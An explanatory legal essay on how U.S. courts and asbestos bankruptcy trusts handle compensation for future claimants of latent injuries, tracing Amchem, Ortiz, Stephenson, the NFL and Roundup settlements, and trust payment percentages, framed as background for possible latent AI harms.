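# Amchem v. Windsor and compensation for future victims of latent AI harms

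## Amchem v. Windsor: a settlement for people who were not yet ill

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) is the leading American decision on whether a class action can settle the claims of people who are not yet ill. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and building materials, can cause lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen). Some of these diseases take as long as forty years to appear. A latent harm is an injury that appears long after the exposure or event that caused it. Artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause latent harms, and some legal scholars who write about AI have looked to asbestos litigation for guidance.

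When an illness has a long latency, a company cannot end its liability by paying everyone who has sued, because some former workers who feel well today will fall ill in ten or thirty years. A person who has been exposed to a hazard but has not yet fallen ill or sued is a future claimant; court papers also use the terms "futures" and "exposure-only" claimant. Nobody can list the future claimants in advance, and many of them don't know they would be on the list. Yet the company cannot end its liability without limiting their right to sue.

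By 1991, between 13 and 21 million Americans had worked around asbestos, and a committee of federal judges had reported predictions of as many as 265,000 asbestos deaths by 2015. The judges warned that companies might run out of money and that future claimants "may lose altogether". They asked for a national compensation scheme, which only Congress could create. Congress did not act, and lawyers turned to the class action instead.

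### Class actions and Rule 23

In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of many others, and the result binds them all. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs when such a suit may go forward and when the parties may settle it. A judge who allows the suit "certifies" the class.

The Supreme Court decided *Amchem* on two of the rule's requirements. Adequacy of representation requires that those who speak for a class share its members' interests. Predominance, which applies to class actions for damages like this one, requires that the questions members have in common outweigh the questions particular to each of them. Members of a damages class also have a right to opt out of the class and sue alone, and the court must see that they receive the best practicable notice of that right. If the parties settle, a judge must approve the terms.

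The committee that drafted the modern class action rule in 1966 thought mainly of harms spread over many people and often too small for any one of them to take to court. Someone dying of mesothelioma, by contrast, has a large claim and good reason to want control of it. The committee also advised that accidents injuring many people would not ordinarily suit a class action.

### What the companies and the lawyers agreed

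In 1991 a panel of federal judges moved the pending federal asbestos suits to one court in Philadelphia. Talks about settling all claims, present and future, collapsed after the plaintiffs' lawyers refused an offer that November. Twenty former asbestos manufacturers, including Union Carbide, Pfizer and United States Gypsum, kept trying to settle. Acting together as the Center for Claims Resolution, they approached two leading plaintiffs' lawyers, Ronald Motley and Gene Locks.

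Motley and Locks already had thousands of clients with suits under way, called their "inventory". The companies told the lawyers that they would resist settling those suits without "some kind of protection for the future". So the lawyers bargained over the rights of future claimants, who were not their clients, while their own clients' payment depended on the companies' confidence in those talks. Once a deal on future claims looked likely, the companies settled the inventory separately. In *Georgine v. Amchem Products, Inc.* (1994), the trial court's ruling on the settlement, Judge Lowell Reed counted 3,922 claims in the agreements with Locks's firm and more than 10,000 in those with Motley's firm and its affiliates. One of the inventory agreements was worth more than $200 million.

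On 15 January 1993, the two sides filed a class action complaint, an answer, a finished settlement of more than 100 pages and a request to certify the class. They never intended to hold a trial. The class included everyone who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos through their own work or that of a spouse or household member, and who had not sued the companies by that date. It also included their relatives. Nine lead plaintiffs represented the whole class, with no subclasses (smaller groups, each with its own representatives). According to Reed, four of the nine cases involved mesothelioma, one plaintiff had changes in the lining of the lungs but no disability, and four were healthy. In *Mass Tort Settlement Class Actions*, a study for the research arm of the federal courts, Jay Tidmarsh (1998) pointed out that none of the nine had lung cancer or asbestosis.

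Under the settlement, the companies would pay for mesothelioma, lung cancer, certain other cancers, and non-malignant conditions such as asbestosis. Mesothelioma victims would be paid the most, between $20,000 and $200,000. A few "extraordinary" cases could receive more, about $300,000 on average for mesothelioma, but no more than 3 percent of the cancer claims could qualify. Objectors said that mesothelioma victims in California recovered $419,674 on average in the ordinary courts.

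None of these sums rose with inflation. The parties could renegotiate the schedule after ten years, but Reed noted that they could change the amounts by no more than 20 percent. Ten years of inflation at 3 percent a year would raise prices by about 34 percent, so even the largest permitted increase would have left a later victim worse off than an earlier one with the same disease.

The parties also capped the number of claims the companies would pay each year for each disease. A claim over the cap went to the front of the line the next year. Some claims would bring no payment, even in states whose law recognised them. Healthy people gave up claims for fear of cancer, increased risk of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. People with scarring on the lining of the lungs but no impairment could not be paid until they developed a disease on the schedule. Spouses and other relatives gave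 up claims for loss of consortium, meaning the loss of a victim's companionship.

Class members could opt out of the settlement between November 1993 and late January 1994. After that, a class member who fell ill and rejected the companies' offer could go to court only as part of a small yearly quota, and could not claim punitive damages. Tidmarsh explained that others would have to wait for a place in a later year. People who did not meet the medical criteria could not sue at all. The companies could withdraw after ten years, but unpaid class members would then regain the right to sue any company that left.

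In exchange, the companies gave up nearly all their defences against future claimants, including the argument that a victim had sued too late. A person compensated for asbestosis could also claim again if they later developed cancer.

### Why the majority said no

Reed approved the settlement in 1994 after hearing 29 witnesses over 18 days. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that approval in 1996, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its decision on 25 June 1997. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for six justices. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, dissented in part, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not take part.

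The trial court had found predominance because class members shared exposure to the companies' asbestos and an interest in quick, fair payment without the cost of the ordinary courts. It considered whether the settlement served that interest to be an overriding common question. Ginsburg answered that predominance depends on the questions that make each person's case a real dispute, which exist before any settlement. Any group of people with an offer in front of them shares an interest in the offer being fair. If that were enough, parties could satisfy the predominance requirement simply by settling, and the requirement would have no effect in cases where nobody plans a trial.

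The only remaining common factor was exposure to asbestos, which was not enough. Class members had breathed fibres from different products, in different ways and for different lengths of time. Some smoked, which complicates the proof of what caused a lung cancer. Some were dying, and others might never fall ill. State laws differed on whether a healthy person could claim anything. Ginsburg thought a class action over a mass injury might still qualify if the injuries arose from a single disaster. She added that cases of consumer fraud, securities fraud and price-fixing often pass the test easily.

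Justice Ginsburg's reasoning on adequacy of representation matters more for latent harm. People who are already ill want generous payments now, while people who are exposed but healthy want a large, inflation-protected fund that will still be there when they need it. The Third Circuit had added that future claimants would want a real chance to opt out later, and rules on causation that could change with medical knowledge. This settlement instead froze "the science of 1993". People who were already ill could reasonably give up all of these protections in exchange for larger payments.

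The trial court had seen no such conflict. It reasoned that any named plaintiff might one day have a claim in any disease category, and so had reason to seek high payments in all of them. That is reasonable for a healthy plaintiff but much less convincing for someone with mesothelioma. Three of the lead plaintiffs with that disease died while the case was under way, and they had little reason to bargain for payments that would keep pace with inflation until 2015.

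Ginsburg also thought the companies' ability to pay did not remove the conflict. The missing inflation adjustment, the small quota for leaving and the unpaid family claims were all choices about who would get what, made to limit the companies' total bill. The named plaintiffs had made those choices while representing everyone at once. She wrote that the deal offered "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for the different groups it would bind. She pointed to separate representation as the remedy, with each group's representatives understanding that they speak for that group alone.

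The majority did not say how far such division would have to go. Tidmarsh tried to list the groups: one for each disease, each split into present, near-future and far-future claimants, and probably split again by state law.

The U.S. Supreme Court also declined to decide whether the lawyers themselves had a disqualifying conflict. The evidence was mixed. Roger Cramton, an ethics professor, testified before Reed that a lawyer could not properly settle for many existing clients while bargaining for the future class. Reed preferred the view of another ethics professor, Geoffrey Hazard, that lawyers commonly represent two groups against the same defendant. The legal ethicist Carrie Menkel-Meadow took a position between them in *Ethics and the Settlements of Mass Torts*. She had declined to sign a law professors' brief in the case, but agreed that a strict application of some ethics rules suggested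 violations. A court-appointed investigator compared the inventory deals with earlier deals by the same lawyers and found small differences in both directions. That is some evidence against a payoff, but it does not show that anyone had bargained for future claimants alone.

### Notice, and the questions left open

The right to opt out does little for people who do not know they have a decision to make. The companies spent millions of dollars on letters, television and newspaper advertisements and union mailings, and the trial court found that more than six million people received the materials. The Supreme Court majority still had grave doubts about whether notice could be adequate. Some workers did not know they had ever breathed asbestos. Others knew, but could not judge at fifty whether a payment schedule would suit a disease they might have at seventy. The class also included victims'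 future spouses and children, who could not have learned from any advertisement that they were members.

According to Margaret Balonis, one of the objectors, her husband, Casimir, was exposed to asbestos in the late 1940s and was diagnosed with mesothelioma in May 1994, about four months after the opt-out period closed. When the couple sued in Maryland, they faced a contempt charge for violating the trial court's order against separate suits. Casimir died in October 1996.

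Trial Lawyers for Public Justice's brief against the settlement, *Amchem Products, Inc., et al. v. George Windsor, et al*, contrasts it with earlier class settlements that covered future injuries from heart valves and breast implants. People know whether they have a heart valve or an implant, but they may not know that they were exposed to asbestos. The brief is an advocate's document, and the justices did not go as far as its wider argument that the Constitution forbids any class settlement of these future injuries. They did not rule on notice because the class had already failed on other grounds. Ginsburg wrote only that it was a grave question whether adequate notice could ever reach "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous".

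The U.S. Supreme Court also left open the more basic question of whether future claimants can be in a federal class action at all. *Amchem* is authority on how to represent them if they can. Federal courts may hear only real disputes between parties with a concrete stake, a requirement called standing. The objectors argued that healthy people had suffered no injury, so they could not sue in federal court and nobody could settle for them there. One Third Circuit judge agreed. Ginsburg did not decide the issue because she reasoned that it would arise only if the class was valid, and it was not. She mentioned a decision from the same term in which the justices refused to let a healthy railway worker exposed to asbestos recover for emotional distress or collect a lump sum for medical monitoring. That decision interpreted a federal railway statute, so it did not settle the standing question.

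### Breyer's dissent and the majority's reply

Breyer thought his colleagues had underrated how badly the ordinary courts were serving victims. Victims received 39 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation, and the other 61 cents went to lawyers and other costs. Asbestos suits took twice as long as other civil suits. About half of them concerned thickening or scarring of the lung lining, whose harmfulness was disputed, while some of the sickest people received little or nothing. He contrasted that record with the settlement, which would pay an estimated $1.3 billion to perhaps 100,000 people in its first ten years.

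Breyer also argued that the deal was better for future claimants than Ginsburg's opinion implied, and Reed's findings support him on several points. Under the ordinary system, a worker with a mild condition often had to sue early or lose the right to sue. In more than 90 percent of the claims these companies had settled, the claimant gave up all further claims, including any later claim for cancer. The settlement would have ended both practices. About a dozen of the companies had won a ruling in an asbestos case that they were not liable, so their promise to drop their defences had real value. Breyer suggested that an inflation adjustment might matter less than these benefits if most class members were old and unlikely to be claiming decades later.

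Breyer accepted that the conflict between the ill and the exposed was serious but denied that it was special to class actions, because whenever one defendant injures many people, each person who settles leaves less for the rest. In a class action, at least a judge looks after those still to come, which nobody does in separate suits. He also worried that subclasses could multiply the disputes until no settlement was possible. He would have sent the case back, though he did not say that the settlement was fair, because the Third Circuit had wrongly refused to count the settlement in favour of the class and because trial judges are better placed to weigh more than 300 findings of fact.

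Ginsburg agreed that a settlement is relevant. A judge need not ask, for instance, whether a trial would be manageable if there will be no trial. But the requirements that protect absent class members call for "undiluted, even heightened" attention, because the judge will have no later chance to adjust the class as the facts come out. Judges must also approve the settlement's terms, but they have no power to let that approval replace the requirements. Ginsburg thought the requirements mattered in practice too, because lawyers who cannot go to trial cannot use the threat of one to get a better offer, and a judge who sees only a finished bargain hears mainly from people who want it approved.

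The worry about one-sided hearings was weak on these facts. Reed let the objectors gather evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and Tidmarsh, who criticised the settlement on other grounds, counted the fairness hearing among its strengths. The point about bargaining power is much stronger, and the best evidence for it is Reed's own treatment of inflation. The companies offered nothing to rebut the case for an inflation adjustment, and Reed conceded that a "picture perfect negotiator" might have won one. He approved the deal anyway because its other advantages made it reasonable as a whole. Judges reviewing a settlement can do little else, since they generally cannot rewrite its terms. Breyer may have been right that future claimants would have given up inflation protection for the other benefits, but no one whose only job was to represent them had made that trade.

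The majority could not offer a better outcome to the exposed workers, who went back to the system Breyer had described. Ginsburg acknowledged a sensible argument that a nationwide administrative scheme would be the best way to compensate victims, but said that adopting one was up to Congress. She also noted that nobody in the case had relied on a limited fund, a pool of money too small to pay all claims, which can justify a class that members may not leave. Lawyers in a case against another manufacturer, Fibreboard, were already making that argument.

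## Ortiz v. Fibreboard and later attempts to bind future claimants

Fibreboard was mainly a timber company, but from the 1920s to 1971 it also made asbestos products for high-temperature industrial uses. By the early 1990s it faced thousands of new injury claims a year and had nearly used up the insurance it could count on. It tried to settle its future claims through a class action with no right to opt out. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that settlement on 23 June 1999, two years after *Amchem*.

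The legal basis for such a class is a limited fund. In a 1909 New York case, for example, a man took money from more than 150 people for steamship tickets, spent it and fled, leaving only a $15,000 bond to repay them. The bond could not cover everyone's losses, so if the customers had sued one by one, the first few would have emptied it. A single suit let the court divide the bond in proportion to each person's loss. Nobody could leave the class, because anyone who left and recovered in full would have taken money from the others.

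### Fibreboard's settlement

Fibreboard's most valuable asset was a disputed insurance policy, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999). Continental Casualty had insured Fibreboard from May 1957 to March 1959, with a limit on each claim but none on the total. Pacific Indemnity had provided similar cover for about a year before that. In 1990 a California trial court ruled that the insurers had to pay the claims of anyone exposed to Fibreboard's asbestos before the policies expired, and the insurers appealed. Continental faced almost unlimited liability if they lost, but Fibreboard's victims might have little to collect if they won.

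Both sides therefore had reason to settle before the appeals court ruled. Continental would pay only in exchange for "total peace", which meant a class that no future claimant could leave. With an opt-out, class members could have waited for the ruling, then sued if the policies were valid and taken the settlement if they were not.

The negotiators reached a deal in a coffee shop in Tyler, Texas, around midnight before the August 1993 appeal hearing. The two insurers would pay $1.525 billion of the $1.535 billion settlement. Fibreboard would contribute the other $10 million, all but $500,000 of it from other insurance. The lower courts valued the company at $235 million, so its own $500,000 was about 0.2% of its value. That valuation may have been low, since a buyer paid about $515 million for Fibreboard in 1997 and took on $85 million of its debt.

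The negotiators expected about 186,000 future claims, so the trust would have roughly $8,000 per claim before costs. Claimants would apply to the trust and, if they rejected its offer, go through mediation and arbitration before they could sue it. In a lawsuit, they could recover no more than $500,000 and no punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also insisted on a backup agreement. If the courts rejected the class settlement, the insurers would still give Fibreboard $2 billion to defend itself and to pay the people who won their cases.

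### The three conditions

Justice David Souter, writing for seven justices, drew three conditions from the older limited-fund cases. The claims must add up to more than the fund can pay, the whole fund must go to the claimants, and the claimants must be treated fairly relative to one another. He presumed that a limited-fund class must meet all three, because such a class takes away its members' rights to opt out and to have a jury trial without their consent.

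On the first condition, the lower courts had simply accepted the insurers' $2 billion figure as the most the policies could yield. Souter agreed that a bargain can be good evidence of what an asset is worth if both sides were pushing for the best price. But some of the class's lawyers had also settled 45,000 pending cases for existing clients. Those clients would receive half their money at once, and the other half only if the class settlement succeeded or the insurance dispute ended well. This gave their lawyers a strong reason to accept any deal on future claims that a judge might approve. Souter conceded that an independent valuation might have shown that the fund was too small, but nobody had done one.

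The second condition looks the easiest to apply. Fibreboard had counted its whole net worth as part of the inadequate fund and then kept almost all of it. Souter wrote that this "seems irreconcilable" with the claim that necessity justified the class, but the Court did not decide whether this alone would have barred certification. The trial judge had estimated that the settlement would save more in legal costs than Fibreboard was worth. Souter left open whether a company could ever keep some of its assets as a credit for such savings.

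The settlement failed the third condition in several ways. It left out the 45,000 people whose cases the lawyers had already settled and others with suits still pending. Together they could have made up as much as a third of all expected claimants. Those with settled cases appeared to have received better terms than the class. Within the class, the same lawyers represented the ill and the healthy, despite the conflict that had defeated the *Amchem* settlement. They also represented both people exposed before the Continental policy expired in 1959 and people exposed afterward. The earlier group had more valuable claims because the later group could collect only from Fibreboard.

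The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had approved the deal, saw no problem because the settlement treated all these people alike. Souter answered that treating them alike was also a decision about how to divide the money, which people with stronger claims would probably have opposed.

The Court did not forbid limited-fund classes for mass injuries. But Souter warned that if a company could settle this way for a token contribution, it could avoid the protections that bankruptcy gives creditors.

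### The case for accepting an imperfect deal

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Anthony Kennedy, reluctantly agreed with the result. He wrote that he would side entirely with the dissent if he were designing a system from scratch. But the existing rules bound him, so he thought the mass of asbestos cases "cries out for a legislative solution".

Justice Breyer dissented, again joined by Justice Stevens. He thought the majority had given too little weight to the deadline. Two experts on California insurance law had testified that Fibreboard had a good chance of losing all or much of its coverage, and the trial judge had found no qualified lawyers without conflicts who could have negotiated in time. Breyer also pointed out that a federal appeals judge, not the plaintiffs' lawyers, had suggested settling the pending cases separately. The lawyers then used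 the high settlements in those cases to demand similar amounts for future claimants. Running the settlement fund would take about 15 percent of the money, far less than the 61 percent he had cited in *Amchem*.

Souter replied that if urgency could lower the standard, lawyers hoping for enormous fees would always find something urgent. Breyer's account of the danger in August 1993 is persuasive, but the backup agreement weakens the case for binding everyone afterwards. That agreement was already final when the justices ruled, so the insurance money was still available after they rejected the class settlement.

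Linda Mullenix, a law professor at the University of Texas, raised a broader objection to the two rulings in *Back to the Futures* (2000). She accepted that they vindicated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. But she argued that they also delayed, denied or devalued justice for thousands of people with real injuries, and that most commentators had overlooked this harm. Companies facing latent injuries will not settle unless the deal covers future claims, so making those claims harder to settle can also delay payment to people who are already ill. Breyer's dissent describes an asbestos class action in which 448 of the 3,000 members died while the case was pending.

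Mullenix did not want to return to deals like Fibreboard's, however. She proposed that lawyers for present victims take no part in negotiating future claims, and that someone independent estimate how many future claimants there will be. She observed that under the existing system, hardly anyone has a strong incentive to challenge a low estimate before a judge approves the settlement. If the money runs out after the lawyers have collected their fees and the company has obtained its release, the people running the fund have to deal with the shortfall.

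### Stephenson and the limits of finality

The money did run out in the settlement over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used to strip vegetation in Vietnam. Veterans sued Dow Chemical, Monsanto and other manufacturers in 1979, and the two sides settled in 1984 on the day the trial was due to start. FindLaw's *United States Supreme Court Hears Challenge to Twenty-Year Old Agent Orange Class Action Settlement* puts the value at $180 million.

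The consumer group Public Citizen later supported veterans who challenged the settlement. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae Public Citizen in Support of Respondents* (Peterson and Wolfman, 2003) describes how the deal came to cover people who were not yet ill. The original notice defined the class as those "who were injured". After the opt-out deadline had passed, the companies also obtained a release of all future claims. A second notice mentioned the change but gave nobody a new chance to opt out. The settlement paid for death and total disability only up to the end of 1994.

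Joe Isaacson learned in 1996 that he had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and Daniel Stephenson learned in 1998 that he had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Neither had known about the class action. Both sued, and a trial judge dismissed their cases, ruling that the 1984 settlement bound them.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that decision on 30 November 2001. In *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co.*, Judge Parker (2001) applied *Amchem* and *Ortiz* to the old settlement. The settlement was meant to resolve every future claim but provided nothing for anyone who fell ill after 1994, and the class combined injured and healthy veterans without dividing them into subclasses. Nobody had adequately represented the two men, so the settlement could not bind them. Earlier courts had found that the class as a whole was adequately represented, but Parker reasoned that they had never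 considered people who became ill after the money ran out.

In *Dow Chemical Company v. Stephenson*, decided on 9 June 2003, the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four on Stephenson's claim, with Justice Stevens not participating. The tie left Stephenson's victory in place but set no national precedent. The Court sent Isaacson's case back because of a separate question about moving suits from state to federal court.

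Under the appeal court's ruling, a class member who falls ill twenty years after a judge approves a settlement can ask a different court to decide whether anyone properly represented them. That risk makes a settlement less valuable to the company and may reduce what it will pay, which supports Mullenix's concern about people who are ill now. But barring such challenges would be harsh on someone like Stephenson. Peterson and Wolfman called this a "judicial catch-22": the first court would decide whether he had received due process in a case he had never heard of, and he could not raise the question later.

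Gordon (2023), in *Fairness and Due Process in Class Settlements*, argued that the Second Circuit got the case wrong because *Amchem* does not allow a court to use a term of the settlement, such as the 1994 cut-off, to undo the certification of a class. Gordon reads *Amchem* too strictly. Justice Ginsburg treated the lack of an inflation adjustment as evidence that nobody had bargained for future claimants, and a fund that closes before they fall ill is stronger evidence of that.

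The practical threat to companies was also smaller than it first appeared. Fourteen more sets of plaintiffs joined the two families, according to the Second Circuit's 2008 opinion. The court upheld the dismissal of their claims because the manufacturers had made the herbicide under government contracts, so the veterans received nothing even though they had won the right to sue.

### Settlements designed to last

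The National Football League (NFL) settlement shows that a class action can cover future illness under *Amchem*. Retired players had sued over head injuries that can lead to dementia and other brain diseases decades later. In January 2014 Judge Anita Brody refused preliminary approval of a capped settlement because she feared the money would run out. The league agreed to remove the cap, and Brody approved the new version in 2015. The Third Circuit, which had overturned the *Amchem* settlement, affirmed her approval in 2016.

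In the NFL concussion settlement, players with a diagnosis and players without one formed separate subclasses, each with its own representative and lawyers. The fund had no upper limit, so a payment to one player did not reduce what was left for others. It would operate for 65 years, and awards could rise with inflation. The settlement still had critics, partly because it did not compensate future deaths with chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease that doctors can confirm only after death. The case also had advantages that asbestos litigation lacked. There was a single wealthy defendant, and the roughly 20,000 class members knew they had played professional football.

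Monsanto has had more difficulty settling future claims over its weedkiller Roundup. Users say it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Bayer, which has owned Monsanto since 2018, denies this. Monsanto withdrew its first proposal in 2020 after Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco who oversees many of the cases, expressed doubts. In May 2021 Chhabria rejected a $2 billion version, which would have funded compensation for only about four years even though the cancer can take much longer to appear.

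Bayer then turned to a Missouri state court, which applies its own class action rule but must still respect due process. On 20 November 2026, Judge Timothy Boyer approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*), which Bayer will pay over up to 21 years. The settlement covers people exposed before 17 February 2026, including those who fall ill later. The decision could still be appealed.

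The design responds to some of the objections in *Amchem*. Present and future claimants had separate lawyers, according to AAP's *Court Authorizes Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement for Farmers, Landscapers and Others Exposed to Weed Killers*. The class includes only people who used or bought the product, saw someone apply it or otherwise had reason to know of their exposure. Class members had until 4 June to opt out, Bloomberg Law's *Bayer Wins Court Nod for $7.25 Billion Roundup Settlement* (2026) reported.

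But unlike the NFL's fund, this one has a ceiling, and its payments fall sharply with age. A farm worker diagnosed with an aggressive lymphoma before 60 could receive $165,000 on average, while people diagnosed at 78 or older would receive an average of $10,000. A landscaper who is 60 today and falls ill in 2044 will be in the lowest-paid group, though there is a case for paying more to people who lose more years of life.

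Gerson Smoger, who argued for the Agent Orange veterans in 2003, told the Missouri court that the Roundup settlement was the "worst future settlement that's ever been contemplated". He objected that it denied future claimants punitive damages for decades while the product stayed on the market. The *Future Plaintiffs Objection to Roundup Class* (2026) argued that due process requires either that future claimants choose to join or that they have a real opportunity to leave. Judge Chhabria also had "grave concerns", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has 'Grave Concerns' About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026). He questioned whether a Missouri court could bind people in other states who had not yet developed cancer.

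The argument for settling also grew stronger in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue Bayer in state courts for failing to warn them about cancer, which had been one of their main claims. Lieb reported that some of the patients' lawyers preferred the settlement to the growing risk of getting nothing. A Roundup user who falls ill in 2040 might still try the argument that worked for Stephenson, but will find it much harder to win if the fund is still paying.

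## Asbestos trusts: setting money aside for later victims

Asbestos claims against Fibreboard ended up in a bankruptcy trust, as did those against United States Gypsum, one of the twenty companies behind the *Amchem* settlement. An asbestos trust is a fund that takes over the asbestos claims against a bankrupt company and pays present and future victims. The company usually stays in business, but its victims can no longer sue it. Congress authorised these trusts in 1994, using Johns-Manville's bankruptcy as its model.

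### The Manville trust

When Johns-Manville, the leading American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, it faced 16,500 lawsuits and about 400 new ones every month. But it had $2 billion in assets and was still paying its debts on time, so critics accused it of using bankruptcy to stall its victims. The company replied that future claims and legal costs would exceed $2 billion, according to *Designing Designer Bankruptcy*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*. The courts let the case proceed because a company does not have to be insolvent to reorganise in bankruptcy.

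Four years of negotiation produced a plan under which the reorganised Manville kept its business and a trust took over the injury claims. The bankruptcy court issued a channeling injunction, an order that sent everyone with an asbestos injury claim to the trust and barred them from suing the company. The judge, Burton Lifland, had appointed a representative for future claimants, though no statute required it. Of 52,440 present claimants, 95.8 percent supported the plan.

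The trust received several hundred million dollars in cash and insurance money, but much of its funding would arrive slowly. It held bonds that paid out over decades, up to 80 percent of the company's stock, and a right to as much as 20 percent of annual profits starting in 1992. Austern (2002), the trust's general counsel, told a Senate committee that these assets were worth $2.05 billion in 1988. Smith, in *A Capital Markets Approach to Mass Tort Bankruptcy* (1994), put the figure at about $5 billion.

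The trust opened in November 1988 and began paying claims in full, in the order they arrived. Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims by 2049. More than 132,000 had arrived by the end of 1989. The trust ran short of cash in 1990, and the courts halted nearly all payments until 1995, except to people in urgent medical or financial need.

When regular payments resumed, the Manville trust paid 10 percent of each claim's assessed value. Trusts set this share, called the payment percentage, so that money remains for later claimants. The Manville trust cut its share to 5 percent in June 2001 after another surge in claims. It is now 5.1 percent, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Johns Manville*, a guide for claimants.

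Smith overstated the loss in writing that the trust had paid virtually its whole value to present claimants and lawyers in less than two years. The trust still held stock and bonds. Lederer (2005), the trust's chief financial officer, told the Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that it had paid $3.4 billion by September 2005 and still had about $1.7 billion. But people near the front of the line in 1988 received the full value of their claims, while people with the same disease a decade later received a tenth.

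The second cut halved the payment rate, but payments to the sickest people fell by much less. In 2002 the trust raised its standard value for mesothelioma from $200,000 to $350,000 and tightened the rules for several other conditions. A mesothelioma victim therefore received $17,500 at the 5 percent rate, down from $20,000 at the 10 percent rate.

The forecasts failed mainly because forecasters treated the number of claims as a medical question. Austern explained that they assumed people would fall ill, see a doctor and then find a lawyer. Instead, law firms organised mass screenings and filed claims for many people with minor changes on their X-rays. In 1983, Alexander Walker forecast 45,000 claims by 2009 but warned that such filings could push the total above 600,000. Lederer counted about 573,000 non-cancer claims by 2005. Walker's cancer estimates were much closer.

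### What Congress required

In 1994, Congress added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code), making Manville's arrangement clearly legal for other asbestos companies. The trust must take over the company's asbestos liabilities, and the company must give it stock or other securities and commit to future payments. The trust must also own a majority of the company's voting shares, or have the right to acquire them in specified circumstances. A court can then send all present and future asbestos claims to the trust.

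Before doing so, the judge must find that the company will probably face substantial future demands, that nobody can determine their number, size or timing, and that pursuing them outside the plan would threaten fair treatment. At least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote must approve. Future claimants cannot vote, so the court must appoint someone, usually called a future claims representative, to protect their rights. There must also be "reasonable assurance" that the trust will value and pay similar present and future claims "in substantially the same manner".

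The statute therefore gives future claimants their own negotiator, which they lacked in *Amchem*. The vote protects them much less, because present claimants have little reason to save money for other people. It may not protect the sickest present claimants well either. Courts commonly value every injury claim at $1 for voting purposes, according to *Sorting Bugs and Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy*, another article in the *Texas Law Review*. A person dying of mesothelioma then has the same vote as a person with mild scarring, so lawyers representing thousands of people with minor claims can decide the result.

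Once a court approves the plan, outside supervision largely ends. *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that neither the courts nor the Justice Department's bankruptcy officials had a specific duty to oversee how a trust operates. Trustees manage the money, but a committee for present claimants and the future claims representative must generally consent to major changes, including a new payment percentage.

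### How a wrong forecast hurts later victims

Suppose a trust holds $1 billion and faces 10,000 present claims worth $100,000 each. It expects 10,000 more claims of the same value, for a total of $2 billion, so it pays 50 percent of each claim. The present victims receive $50,000 each, which leaves $500 million for the later ones.

If 30,000 later victims arrive instead of 10,000, their claims are worth $3 billion. The remaining money covers about 17 percent of that, or roughly $16,700 per person, ignoring investment returns. With an accurate forecast, the trust would have paid all 40,000 people 25 percent of their claims. Instead, the earlier victims receive twice that share, and the later victims receive a third less than it.

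This calculation is also correct only if the trust discovers its mistake before it pays any later victims. If it pays the first 5,000 of them at the old rate, it has $250 million left for the other 25,000, enough to pay 10 percent of each claim. If it pays the first 10,000 at that rate, the last 20,000 get nothing.

Overestimating the number of later victims is easier to correct than underestimating it. If only 5,000 come forward, the trust can send extra money to people it has already paid, and section 524(g) specifically mentions supplemental payments. A trust that has paid too much can hardly ask sick people or their widows to return the money. This is a good reason to start with a low payment percentage, but mesothelioma typically kills within one or two years of diagnosis, so a supplemental payment may arrive after the victim has died.

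Smith proposed giving victims shares in the trust that they could sell to investors. The price would reflect the market's estimate of all future claims, and investors who bought shares would take on some of the risk of a bad forecast. Victims who needed cash immediately could sell their shares without emptying the trust. But to price the shares accurately in 1988, investors would have had to foresee the mass screenings, which the court's experts failed to do.

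Modern trusts adjust their payments more gradually than Manville's did, but later claimants still bear each cut. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) cut the percentage it pays on each claim from 8 to 7 on 23 June 2023, after reviewing its assets and expected claims. A claim worth $100,000 would have brought $8,000 before the change and $7,000 after it.

### What the trusts have paid

By 2011 there were 60 asbestos trusts with combined assets of more than $36.8 billion, according to GAO. Through 2010 they had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, or roughly $5,300 per claim. The trusts paid fewer people than claims, because a worker exposed to several companies' products can claim from several trusts. *Mesothelioma and Asbestos Trust Funds*, a page on the patient website Mesothelioma Hope, counted more than 60 active trusts in 2025. The Manville trust had paid over $5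 billion to more than one million claimants as of 2026, according to the law firm Motley Rice.

The most detailed survey of payment rates is *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), by Lloyd Dixon and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. Asbestos defendants and insurers provided part of the funding. The survey covered the 26 largest active trusts and found a median payment percentage of 25, with a range from 1.1 to 100. After applying these percentages, the median standard payment for mesothelioma was $27,000 from a single trust. Public records did not show how much each victim collected from all the trusts, so the survey could not establish whether victims received adequate compensation.

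Some trusts now pay far less than that median. The Celotex Asbestos Trust website still listed 7 percent in 2026, and the Leslie Controls Asbestos Personal Injury Trust set its rate at 6.25 percent in July 2025. A low percentage means that the original company left much less money than its victims' claims were worth. The payments are not always small, though, because trusts assign different values to the same disease.

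Trusts are relatively cheap to run. Dixon and colleagues estimated that about 95 percent of the trusts' spending in 2008 went to claimants, up from between 71 and 75 percent in 2006. The comparable figure for asbestos lawsuits through 2002 was 69 percent. All these figures include the claimants' legal fees. If lawyers take 25 percent, a typical fee in trust cases, victims keep about 71 cents of each dollar a trust spends. The estimate also excludes the cost of the bankruptcy itself, which can be large.

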